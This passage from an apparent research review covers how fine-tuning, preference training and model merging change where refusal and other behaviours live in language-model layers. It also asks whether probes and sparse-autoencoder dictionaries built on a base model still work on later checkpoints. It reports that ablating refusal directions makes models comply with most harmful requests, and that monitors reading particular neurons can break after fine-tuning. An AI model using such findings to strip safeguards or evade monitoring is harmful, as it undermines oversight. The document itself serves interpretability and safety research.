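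A test that strengthened refusal points to somewhat earlier layers. In the SFT version of Qwen, a moderate push along the refusal direction at the layers where that direction was longest cut successful attacks from 32.8% to 15.6%. The same push at the layers with the largest patching effects cut them only from 31.2% to 29.6%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed in either case. The residual stream grows with depth, so an equal push is relatively weaker in later layers, which could explain part of the gap. But together with the OLMo result, this suggests that the layers before the last few mostly determine whether the model refuses, and the last few then produce the wording.

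It is also uncertain how much of the difference between circuits comes from the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained with only one seed, so two SFT runs might differ almost as much as SFT and ORPO. The reasoning-augmented versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so the decision may simply come later in the text. The study also has no patching results for the base models, so its results can't show whether training created a new circuit or strengthened an old one.

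### Models that behave alike can respond differently to the same training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had seen 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO on general preference data.

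After SFT, the six models were within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction-following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusal in all of them, but by different amounts. These are the losses, in percentage points, for two of the six:

| Harmful requests from | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
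| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The gap of about 8 points is much larger than the variation of about 1 point across three seeds. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave a similar result. Both models learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further models on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal on AdvBench fell by 2.6 points in the model trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the model trained on it first. Imitating refusals doesn't seem to explain the protection, because another of the six models was trained on text with more explicit refusal language and showed no consistent benefit.

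The protection shrank when the final text made up a smaller share of pretraining. It averaged 9.1 points across the benchmarks at the early checkpoint, but only about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already seen 4 trillion. Developers may use far more text in their last phase, though, as they did when annealing OLMo-2-7B. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement.

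Lu and colleagues didn't examine the layers, so the source of the hidden difference is unknown. The models may have differed in the location, mechanism or direction of refusal, or in how easily the weights that support refusal change. Two models with matching scores after SFT may therefore respond differently to the next stage. The effect of DPO on refusal also varies. DPO on general helpfulness data reduced refusal in their study, while the released OLMo models still refused nearly all of Labunets's harmful prompts after their own DPO.

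### Reweighting or building

Preference training could reweight the model's existing internal representation of a behaviour, changing how often the model uses it or how strongly it affects the output but not the representation itself. Alternatively, training could build a new representation.

An early study of toxic language suggests that preference training reweights existing mechanisms rather than adding new ones. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO and found that every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The MLP vectors that promote toxic words remained but were activated less. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later examined four models and concluded that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only part of the reduction in toxicity.

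Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tested the two readings more directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they selected a small set of MLP neurons that predicted it and found the main directions in which the activity of those neurons varied. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are $k$ such directions in two checkpoints, the overlap is

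$$S=\frac1k\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2,$$

which is 1 when they span the same space and 0 when they are at right angles. Compared with the base model, the average overlap was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. DPO after SFT didn't bring the directions back. They ended up 29 to 36 degrees from the base model's, compared with 22 to 28 degrees after SFT alone.

DPO may have preserved the directions partly because it taught the model less. Wang and colleagues trained some versions to be more sycophantic and others less. After SFT, the two kinds scored 0.89 and 0.44 on one measure of sycophancy, but after DPO they scored 0.37 and 0.34. Training that barely changes a behaviour would not be expected to change its representation much. A fairer comparison would match SFT and DPO runs by how much the behaviour changed.

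Refusal is the best evidence that preference and safety training add new mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for truth and falsehood stayed very similar between the base model and its post-trained versions, and the base model's truth direction influenced true-or-false answers in the post-trained models about as well as their own did. The refusal direction changed substantially in the same models. This difference makes sense, because predicting ordinary text requires some information about what is true but seldom requires declining a request.

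The evidence suggests that SFT builds most of the refusal mechanism and that later preference training mainly reweights it. This may have more to do with the order of the stages than with the methods. Developers usually put example refusals into the SFT data, so preference training starts from a model that already refuses. ORPO, which had no SFT stage before it and had to teach refusal from scratch, also produced a direction unlike the base model's.

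Refusal may also be unusually simple. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tried to reproduce general preference training in Gemma-2-2B by adding one fixed direction at layer 12, which reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39. It still concludes that no fixed direction can capture preferences that depend on context. The qualities that improve an answer to a cooking question have little in common with those that improve a poem, so there's no reason to expect a single direction for both.

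### What is known about RLHF by layer

Direct comparisons of a model's layers just before and just after RLHF are very scarce, and none of these experiments includes one. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that generate new answers during training so that every method they compared used the same training data. The OLMo checkpoints cover DPO and RLVR, but not RLHF with a learned reward.

In the closest attempt, *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time. On 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, copying activations from the middle layers did most to make the base model favour the preferred answer. Chaudhury concludes that a narrow band around layer 8 of 16 holds the effect of preference training. However, the Instruct model also went through SFT and everything else Meta did after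 the base model, so the effect can't be attributed to preference training alone.

The supporting analysis is also weak. Chaudhury fitted a regression to predict the effect from how far each layer's activations had changed, and only layer 8 received a non-zero coefficient. The method tends to keep just one of several closely related predictors, such as neighbouring layers. The coefficient was negative, so a larger change at layer 8 went with a smaller effect.

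*The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines Tulu-3-8B, a model based on Llama, which sometimes withholds cultural knowledge that it has. The paper traces this to the DPO stage of training and to around layers 17 and 18 of 32. Removing the refusal direction at layer 17 eliminated every refusal in a set of 20 questions, but removing random directions there eliminated 88% of them, so the result is weak evidence that layer 17 has a special role. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that ordinary DPO spreads its weight changes fairly evenly across the layers, though their effect on behaviour could still be concentrated in some of them.

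## Do the roles survive when models are merged?

Merging seems to preserve the roles of early and late layers when the models come from the same base model and haven't changed much from it. Most of the evidence is indirect, because most studies report only the merged model's scores. A good score is still evidence that the models use similar directions to represent information, because layers from separately trained models can work together only if each layer gets its input in roughly the form it received during training.

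### Two ways to merge, in miniature

Suppose layer 1 of a model records that the input is a question by writing to the residual stream along some direction, and layer 2 reads along the same direction. Model A uses the unit vector $a$ for both steps, and model B uses the unit vector $b$, at an angle $\theta$ to $a$. In each model, layer 2 reads the signal at full strength, since $a\cdot a=b\cdot b=1$.

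Layer replacement takes whole layers from each model. With layer 1 from B and layer 2 from A, the signal that arrives is

$$b\cdot a=\cos\theta.$$

Weight averaging gives both layers the average of the two vectors, so the signal is

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}.$$

| Angle between the models' directions | Signal after layer replacement | Signal after weight averaging |
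|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Averaging weakens every connection between layers throughout the model, even though it looks gentler than replacement, which weakens only the connections that run from one model's layers to the other's. The rotation theorem in *SliceGPT* gives an extreme case, in which two models produce identical output for every input but their layers can't be mixed.

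Some of the earlier experiments were merges of this kind, including the block swaps between base and fine-tuned OLMo2 models and the transplants of RL-trained layers in vision-language models. In those experiments, one model was trained directly from the other. Merging two specialist models is a harder test because both have diverged from the base model in different ways.

### Layer swapping in 2024

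In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could do mathematics in languages with almost no mathematical training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems to make mathematics experts, and on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese to make language experts. Each run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

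They then looked at where the weights had changed. In the mathematics experts, the bottom 16 of the 32 layers had hardly changed. In the language experts, the attention weights had changed most in the first couple of layers and the last couple. A mathematics expert kept all of its improvement when they reset its first five and last two layers to their original weights. So they replaced those layers with the language expert's and kept the middle of the mathematics expert.

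These are average scores on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The merged columns average scores across the nine pairings of three mathematics experts with three language experts.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language experts | Mathematics experts | Weight averaging | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
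| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping layers beat both experts in Swahili and Telugu for all nine pairs. In Bengali and Japanese, the default version scored below the mathematics experts. The gains are modest and a little uncertain. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so a single model's score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the nine pairs share the same six experts. The evidence that the experts' layers are compatible is much clearer, because none of these merges broke the model.

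This was not a very demanding test, though. The original design included transition zones, a few layers of averaged weights at each join to smooth the change between models, but these made no significant difference. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the experts had trained only briefly, so their activations were still similar. They expected longer training to make the transition zones necessary.

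### The same idea after much longer training

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) come close to that longer test in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base into six specialists, each trained on about 10 billion tokens to write out its reasoning in a different language: English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. They then replaced layers 13–22 of the 36 layers in each of the other specialists with the same layers from the English one, with no transition zones.

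As a target, they also trained models that read questions and write answers in the local language but reason in English. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

| Language | Native specialist | With English middle layers | Reasoning in English | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 89% |
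| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | all |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 27% |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 60% |

The merged models still reasoned in the local language almost 100% of the time. The averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, partly because the merged models outscored the English-reasoning ones on easier problems and on code. On competition mathematics, where the gap was widest, the swap closed only 22–50% of it. The French figure is probably also a little high, since the researchers chose the window of layers by its French scores.

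To see why the middle layers might be interchangeable, Lasbordes and colleagues compared the specialists' updates (each specialist's weights minus the base model's). In layers 13–22, the average cosine similarity between two languages' updates was about 0.6, whereas unrelated updates of this size would have a similarity close to zero. Similarity was low at both ends of the stack, although the updates there were about as large. They also report that a single shared direction accounts for 65–74% of the variation between updates in the middle layers, but this adds little to the similarity result, because six updates of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.6 would already give $(1+5\times0.6)/6$, or 67%.

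This fits the three-stage account, although part of the agreement between the specialist models comes from their training data. The six training sets were translations of the same English examples, so the models were trained on the same problems and the same reasoning. Agreement might be much lower among models specialised in unrelated subjects.

Two of the control experiments are better evidence about roles than the headline scores. In one, the researchers replaced the French specialist's middle layers with those from the German or Chinese specialist. Its average score barely changed, at 72.1 and 72.3 compared with 72.4 with its own layers. They present this as evidence that the improvement comes specifically from English. It is also some of the best evidence in the merging literature that roles are stable, because ten layers from a model trained on 10 billion tokens of another language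 could replace the French specialist's own with almost no loss.

In the other, they moved the ten-layer window up and down the stack. Windows that ended by layer 22 left the reasoning in French, while windows that reached further made the model switch to English, evidently because the English late layers set the output language. In Chinese the switch came earlier. With the 13–22 window, about 60% of the reasoning reverted to English, and ending the window at layer 20 fixed this. So even within one base model, the late stage can start a couple of layers earlier or later depending on the language.

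### Averaging one third of a model after RLHF

RLHF often makes a model worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, a loss known as the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) recovered some of the lost ability by averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. This lowered the reward somewhat, but it balanced ability and reward better than almost any other method they tried.

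They then averaged only part of the model. They divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an early third (layers 1–8), a middle third (9–17) and a late third (18–26). For the chosen third $i$, they set

$$\theta^{[i]}=\alpha\,\theta^{[i]}_{\text{after}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{[i]}_{\text{before}}$$

and left the other two as they were after RLHF. The early third gave the best trade-off. Averaging it improved both the reward and the language tasks, and the same happened when they trained with DPO or with PPO, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

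Their explanation is that all tasks share low-level features, such as good representations of words. Two models may rely on partly different features of this kind, so their average can use more of them and fails less often. The supporting theorem covers a simplified classifier with one layer of features, which is much simpler than a transformer. Another explanation also fits. RLHF may have changed the early layers in ways that didn't improve the reward and somewhat harmed everything else, and averaging partly undid those changes. Either way, the later layers still worked with early layers closer to their old weights, so RLHF can't have changed the connection between them very much.

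### What happens inside an averaged model

Most measurements of averaged models' activations come from image classifiers, and it's uncertain how far they apply to language models. In *SE-Merging*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) merged eight vision transformers, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset. For every test image, they checked which of the eight fine-tuned models had activations closest to the merged model's. In the last layer it was nearly always the model fine-tuned on that image's dataset, while in earlier layers the match was less reliable. This suggests that the merged model takes on the relevant fine-tuned model's representation late. However, the closest model's activations may still be quite different from the merged model's, and the fine-tuned models may be easier to tell apart in the layers where they differ most.

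In *RegMean++*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that the CKA similarity between a merged vision model and its source models falls with depth. They suggest that small changes in early layers accumulate. RegMean, the merging method they tested, chooses each layer's weights to match the source models' outputs as closely as possible on the inputs that layer received in those models. But a layer in the merged model gets its input from the merged layers below it. Fitting each layer on those inputs instead raised average accuracy on eight image tasks from 82.4% to 84.4%.

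They also tried careful fitting at some depths and plain averaging at the rest:

| Layers fitted carefully (of 12) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| 1–4 | 67.8% |
| 5–8 | 77.2% |
| 9–12 | 75.7% |
| 5–12 | 83.5% |
| All | 84.4% |

In this vision model, only the early layers tolerated plain averaging. The advantage of careful fitting did not carry over to language models. Merges of Llama-3.1-8B specialists averaged 45.7 on language benchmarks with the new method and 48.5 with plain averaging. Nguyen and colleagues report only scores for the language models, so it is unclear which layers were responsible for the difference.

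Another vision study, *LARV* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), found that "conflict" was highest in the shallow layers and fell with depth, which seems to contradict the earlier finding about early layers. Its conflict score tests whether multiplying the merged update and the original weight matrix in a different order changes the result, so it doesn't directly measure whether the tasks disagree with one another. Halving the update in shallow layers and enlarging it in deep ones improved every merging method they tried. Plain averaging of eight models also leaves only a fraction of each model's update, so both studies are consistent with early layers doing best when they stay near their original weights.

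*RECALL* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on different tasks and found that their activations were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the deeper ones. The similarity score depends on absolute distance, though, so part of the divergence may only reflect larger activations in deeper layers. The comparison also covers only the models that went into the merge, so it doesn't show what the merged model's activations looked like.

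Neither the mathematics experts nor the RLHF model lost anything when their early layers were moved back towards the original weights. The language experts are the exception, because mathematics performance in Swahili improved when the merged model took its first layers from the Swahili expert. Similarly, continued pretraining on Indic languages needed changes in Gemma's early layers.

### Has anyone measured the roles themselves?

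The most direct attempt involves a vision-language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, merged the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-8B with a mathematics model. Both descend from Llama 3 8B, and the merged weights were

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+0.9\,(\theta_{\text{vision}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+0.1\,(\theta_{\text{maths}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

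On an image benchmark, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 28.9% on mathematical questions and fell from 51.7% to 48.7% on general questions.

They disabled one layer's attention or MLP at a time by overwriting its weights with a constant. Before the merge, the early-to-middle layers mattered most for both general and mathematics questions. After it, general questions depended on much the same layers, but disabling almost any layer hurt performance on mathematics questions more than before. They conclude that perception stayed in the early-to-middle layers and that the merge spread reasoning across nearly all the layers.

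The conclusion about perception looks reasonable, but the one about reasoning is less well supported, because the merged model had more accuracy to lose and wrote much longer solutions. On some types of problem, its answers were more than 250% longer, which gives a damaged layer many more chances to make the answer wrong. Overwriting weights with a constant is also a harsh intervention and has the same spoofing problem as zeroing a layer.

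A gentler test restored LLaVA's own weights in the merged model, one layer at a time. Mathematical accuracy dropped noticeably from about layer 5 onwards, so the new ability depended on most of the layers after the first few. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025) describes a method that selects which components to merge. In a LLaVA model, it selected mostly MLPs in layers 17–31, so the early layers were again left largely unchanged.

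The two layer-swapping studies of text-only models report scores and output language, but neither includes a layer-removal profile of a merged model like the ones Nepal and colleagues made for RLVR. Such a profile would show, for example, whether a merged Qwen model depends on the same layer for arithmetic as its source models.

### Repeated layers: does a role follow the weights or the position?

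Repeating a block of layers places a copy of its weights at a new depth. The copy would do whatever layers at that depth normally do if position determined its role, but it should perform the same function as the original if the weights determine it, provided that it can use its new input.

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated or removed every block of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, without retraining, and tested each modified model on exam questions in six subjects. Repeating layers 18–22 improved accuracy. Repeating or removing a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Removing layers above layer 25 did little harm. The same two boundaries, at layers 6 and 25, appeared when they compared the token distributions read from each layer.

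This pattern suggests that a layer keeps its role when its weights are placed elsewhere in the network, within limits. A middle block can take its own output as input because the representation keeps roughly the same form across the middle of the network. A block that starts below layer 6 and ends above it changes that form, so a second pass gives it a kind of input it never received in training.

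A 36-layer model has 666 such blocks, and picking the best one after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement. Westerhoff and colleagues examined an earlier method that learned which layers to skip or repeat for each question, and found that its gain came entirely from repairing the format of the answers. They also found that when a combination of edits corrected a wrong answer, undoing a single edit usually brought the error back.

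*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports similar gains from repeating layers, describing them as modest but consistent. *CircuitProbe* (2026) cites improvements of 5–16% on reasoning benchmarks, with useful blocks at layers 7–9 in Qwen2.5-32B and 12–14 in Devstral-24B. These blocks are about an eighth and a third of the way up, while the best block in Qwen3-8B was just past the middle. The relative depth of a useful block in one model is therefore a poor guide to which block will help in another.

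Training after the copying lets the new layers adapt to their position. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start shallow and gain depth during pretraining by duplicating middle layers. Each copy then trains separately. A 24-layer model grown this way scored 18.2% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.6% for an ordinary model of the same size, and used about 80% as much training compute.

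Its layers still differed from those at the same depths in an ordinary model. The attention layers' contribution to the residual stream rose and fell every four layers, matching the size of the blocks added during growth, and the model depended more on its later layers than the ordinary model did. Repeating a middle block of the finished model once more, which wasn't done in training, as much as doubled accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks. The copies thus kept a trace of their origin through the rest of pretraining, even though nothing forced their weights to stay alike.

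### When the models are not close relatives

The successful merges of separate specialists all combined models with a common base. Without one, there is no reason to expect two networks to have the same feature in the same place. Neuron 5 in one MLP might respond to questions while neuron 5 in the other responds to dates, and averaging their weights would produce a neuron that responds well to neither. Wang, Deng and colleagues point to methods that reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. In a transformer, reordering the MLP neurons would not be enough, because the two networks' residual streams could also differ by a rotation.

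A common ancestor doesn't guarantee success either. Transplanting early layers failed between two French encoders that shared an ancestor but had different training objectives. The amount of training doesn't reliably indicate how far apart two models are. The Qwen3 specialists stayed compatible after 10 billion tokens each, probably because they were trained with the same objective and even on the same examples. Nobody has established how large an update can be before layers become incompatible, and Bandarkar and colleagues list this among their open questions.

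A merged model's good results on mathematics in French also don't show that a deception probe trained before the merge still works. Checking this requires running the probe on the merged model, whether the merge combined full sets of weights or only LoRA adapters.

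## Do features and circuits found in an earlier checkpoint still describe a later one?

A circuit found in a base model usually still describes its fine-tuned version at the level of attention heads, and a dictionary of features made for the base model usually still reconstructs most of the later model's activations. But both findings rest on averages or a few narrow tasks. Individual neurons change more than attention heads do, and the old dictionary can lose part of a rare signal, such as the one that makes a model refuse a request.

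### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

The best-known early result concerns entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on mathematics makes models much better at it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that the fine-tuned models mostly use the same circuit as the base model. The circuit tracks the position of the right entity both before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models improve mainly because they handle this positional information better. When the circuit found in the base model was run alone in the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole base model.

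Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with artificial tasks. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capability, but usually added a thin "wrapper" that made it look altered or lost. A few steps of training on a related task brought the capability back. They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper in the same way.

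Later comparisons of released models mostly agree. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studies prompts that contradict something the model learned in pretraining. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the same late-layer heads settled the conflict before and after instruction tuning, but their influence differed. The base and instruct circuits had a node overlap of 0.60–0.82. The instruct models were much more likely than the base models to reject a false claim stated in a few words, but not one presented as a coherent passage with evidence.

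According to the paper, tools calibrated on a base model should transfer directly to its instruct version. This goes beyond the evidence, because an overlap of 0.60 leaves a good part of the circuit unmatched, and overlap measures location but not direction.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies prompts with a cue that points to one answer letter. Across 15 checkpoints, a model's attention to that letter predicted how often it followed the cue. Knowing whether a checkpoint was a base or post-trained model barely improved the prediction, as one would expect if post-training adjusts an existing mechanism. However, this attention may partly reflect an answer the model is already forming. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two heads that patching had identified were no better than a probe on random heads at predicting that the model would follow the cue.

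Base and instruct models also largely share the heads that represent which task a prompt calls for, according to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), though the instruct models have more of these heads for most tasks.

The connections between components are less stable. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares the top 5% of connections before fine-tuning with the top 5% after. Connections appeared and disappeared mainly in the middle layers, new components joined the circuit mainly in the middle and later layers, and the shallow layers hardly changed.

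Neurons change the most. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) picks the 200 neurons most relevant to each of three tasks in a base model and in its instruct version. For refusal, the base and instruct sets shared 17 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. The largest overlap for any task was 58 neurons, for naming capital cities in Qwen. But the neurons stayed concentrated in the same layers. In the Llama instruct model, 82–87% of them were in the last three of its 16 layers.

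The paper concludes that fine-tuning replaces the circuit, which is probably too strong. Even if all 200 neurons came from those last three layers, two random selections would share fewer than two on average, so an overlap of 17 is far above chance. A fixed cut-off also exaggerates turnover, since a neuron that drops from 190th to 210th counts as lost. Still, a monitor that reads particular neurons would need to be rebuilt after such a change. This matches the pattern in pretraining, where individual parts changed function more than whole layers did.

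### Testing a dictionary on a later model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the learned dictionary introduced earlier, describes an activation $x$ in two steps:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat x$ is the activation rebuilt from the active features.

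To test a base model's dictionary on the chat version, researchers run the chat model, replace its activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers continue. If the reconstructions are good, the model should predict the next token almost as well as before. The usual score is the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{l_z-l_t}{l_z-l_c}.$$

Here $l_c$ is the loss of the intact model, $l_t$ is the loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and $l_z$ is the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%.

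Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, applied a dictionary trained on the base model to layer 16 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. It recovered 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. They found similar results in Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

These percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are because the baseline is zeroing the layer, which Kissane and colleagues themselves call very unrealistic. Zeroing the layer raised Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, the same loss as guessing at random among its 32,000 tokens, and almost any sensible reconstruction would do better. The base dictionary raised the loss by about 0.10 and the native one by about 0.09, so the comparison between them is still favourable.

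The scores also leave out a few tokens with extremely large activations, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. These are less than 1% of tokens, but the dictionaries reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread through the rest of the model. Training the base dictionary on the chat model's activations for 5 million more tokens fixed this. With no tokens left out of the scores, it was then about as good as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.

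The clear failure was the first version of Gemma 2B, where neither the base model's dictionary nor the chat model's worked on the other model. A plausible explanation is that the two models have unusually different weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* suggests that some individual features may survive in a fine-tuned Gemma-2b even though overall reconstruction is poor.

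Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and transfer may be worse near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies the test to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base dictionaries worked almost as well as native ones at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at the deepest layer tested, where fine-tuning tends to change activations most. Dream isn't a typical language model, but the result is a reason to be careful about reusing a base dictionary at the last layer.

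### The same features, used differently

Prediction loss measures only the errors that affect the next token. A stricter score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which counts every error in the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. In their work on Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for Gemma 2, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found that the two scores can disagree. On text written by the 9-billion-parameter chat model, the base dictionaries raised the prediction loss almost as little as native ones did, but their FVU compared less well. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few new ones with little effect on the next token.

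Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) measured this more systematically in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries on the base models, using web text, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of depth. Switching from web text to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% increase therefore came from the change in text rather than fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations.

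The dictionaries still worked at all three depths. The deepest of these is a quarter of the network away from the output, so the results don't conflict with the failure in Dream's deepest layer.

Galichin and colleagues then found that the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9, on 13% of tokens at the early depth, 17% in the middle and 13% at the late depth. The base dictionary still described the chat activations on these tokens reasonably well, but with different features. The overlap, measured as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each activation uses 100 features, between about 18 and 67 were shared by both models.

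They call this feature drift, meaning that the features persist but the model uses them in other contexts or at other strengths. The overlap figures somewhat overstate the drift because they cover only the tokens where the two models differed most. Weakly active features can also enter or leave the top 100 after small changes.

In a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, for example, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features from the base dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. Galichin and colleagues then combined each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The features chosen using the chat model gave a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, and those chosen using the base model gave 0.34.

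The copy with a cosine of 0.51 to the true direction captures only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Removing it from the activations still made the model comply with about 90% of harmful requests, as many as removing the true direction did. Removing the copy made from the base model's features left about 70% of the responses safe. Adding the first copy made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base-model copy made it refuse fewer than 5%.

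This is good evidence that old features can take part in a new behaviour. The small overlap is harder to interpret. The chat model received the requests with its usual conversation markers, while the base model received them as plain text, so some of the 59 features that differ may reflect the formatting. A dictionary of 65,536 directions can also approximate many things that its original model never used as a unit.

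Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to disturb common features very little. *SAEPO* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base processed the same mathematics and code before and after RL. Of the 1,000 features most often active in the base model, 94.3–97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. In their own RL runs, Du and colleagues found that the features that weakened most included some for faulty text, such as garbled characters and endless line breaks.

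### Losing part of the refusal direction

For safety monitoring, the most relevant comparison is an appendix to a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the public base dictionaries for layers 12–16 and trained copies of them further on chat conversations. They then tested both versions on the chat model. This is how they compared on answers the model had written itself, where the intact model's loss was 0.299:

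| Layer | Loss recovered, base dictionary | Loss recovered, after chat training | Loss added, base dictionary | Loss added, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 100% | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| 13 | 98% | 100% | 0.165 | 0.036 |
| 14 | 98% | 100% | 0.179 | 0.029 |
| 15 | 98% | 100% | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 99% | 100% | 0.128 | 0.028 |

The base and chat-trained dictionaries score nearly the same on the usual measure. But when Yeo and colleagues used them to reconstruct the refusal direction, the base dictionary's version had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original (an angle of about 31 degrees), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees) for the chat-trained dictionary's. In the earlier worked example, a 30-degree error more than doubled the share of missed harmful requests, though real activations are less regular than the example's.

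Yeo and colleagues consider the difference in loss unimportant for their purposes. But the base dictionary added four to seven times as much loss (last two columns), which is hard to see from the percentages. On harmful prompts, the base dictionary recovered more than 100% of the loss at four of the five layers. A chat model isn't trained to predict what users write, so its loss on their prompts is a poor measure of reconstruction quality.

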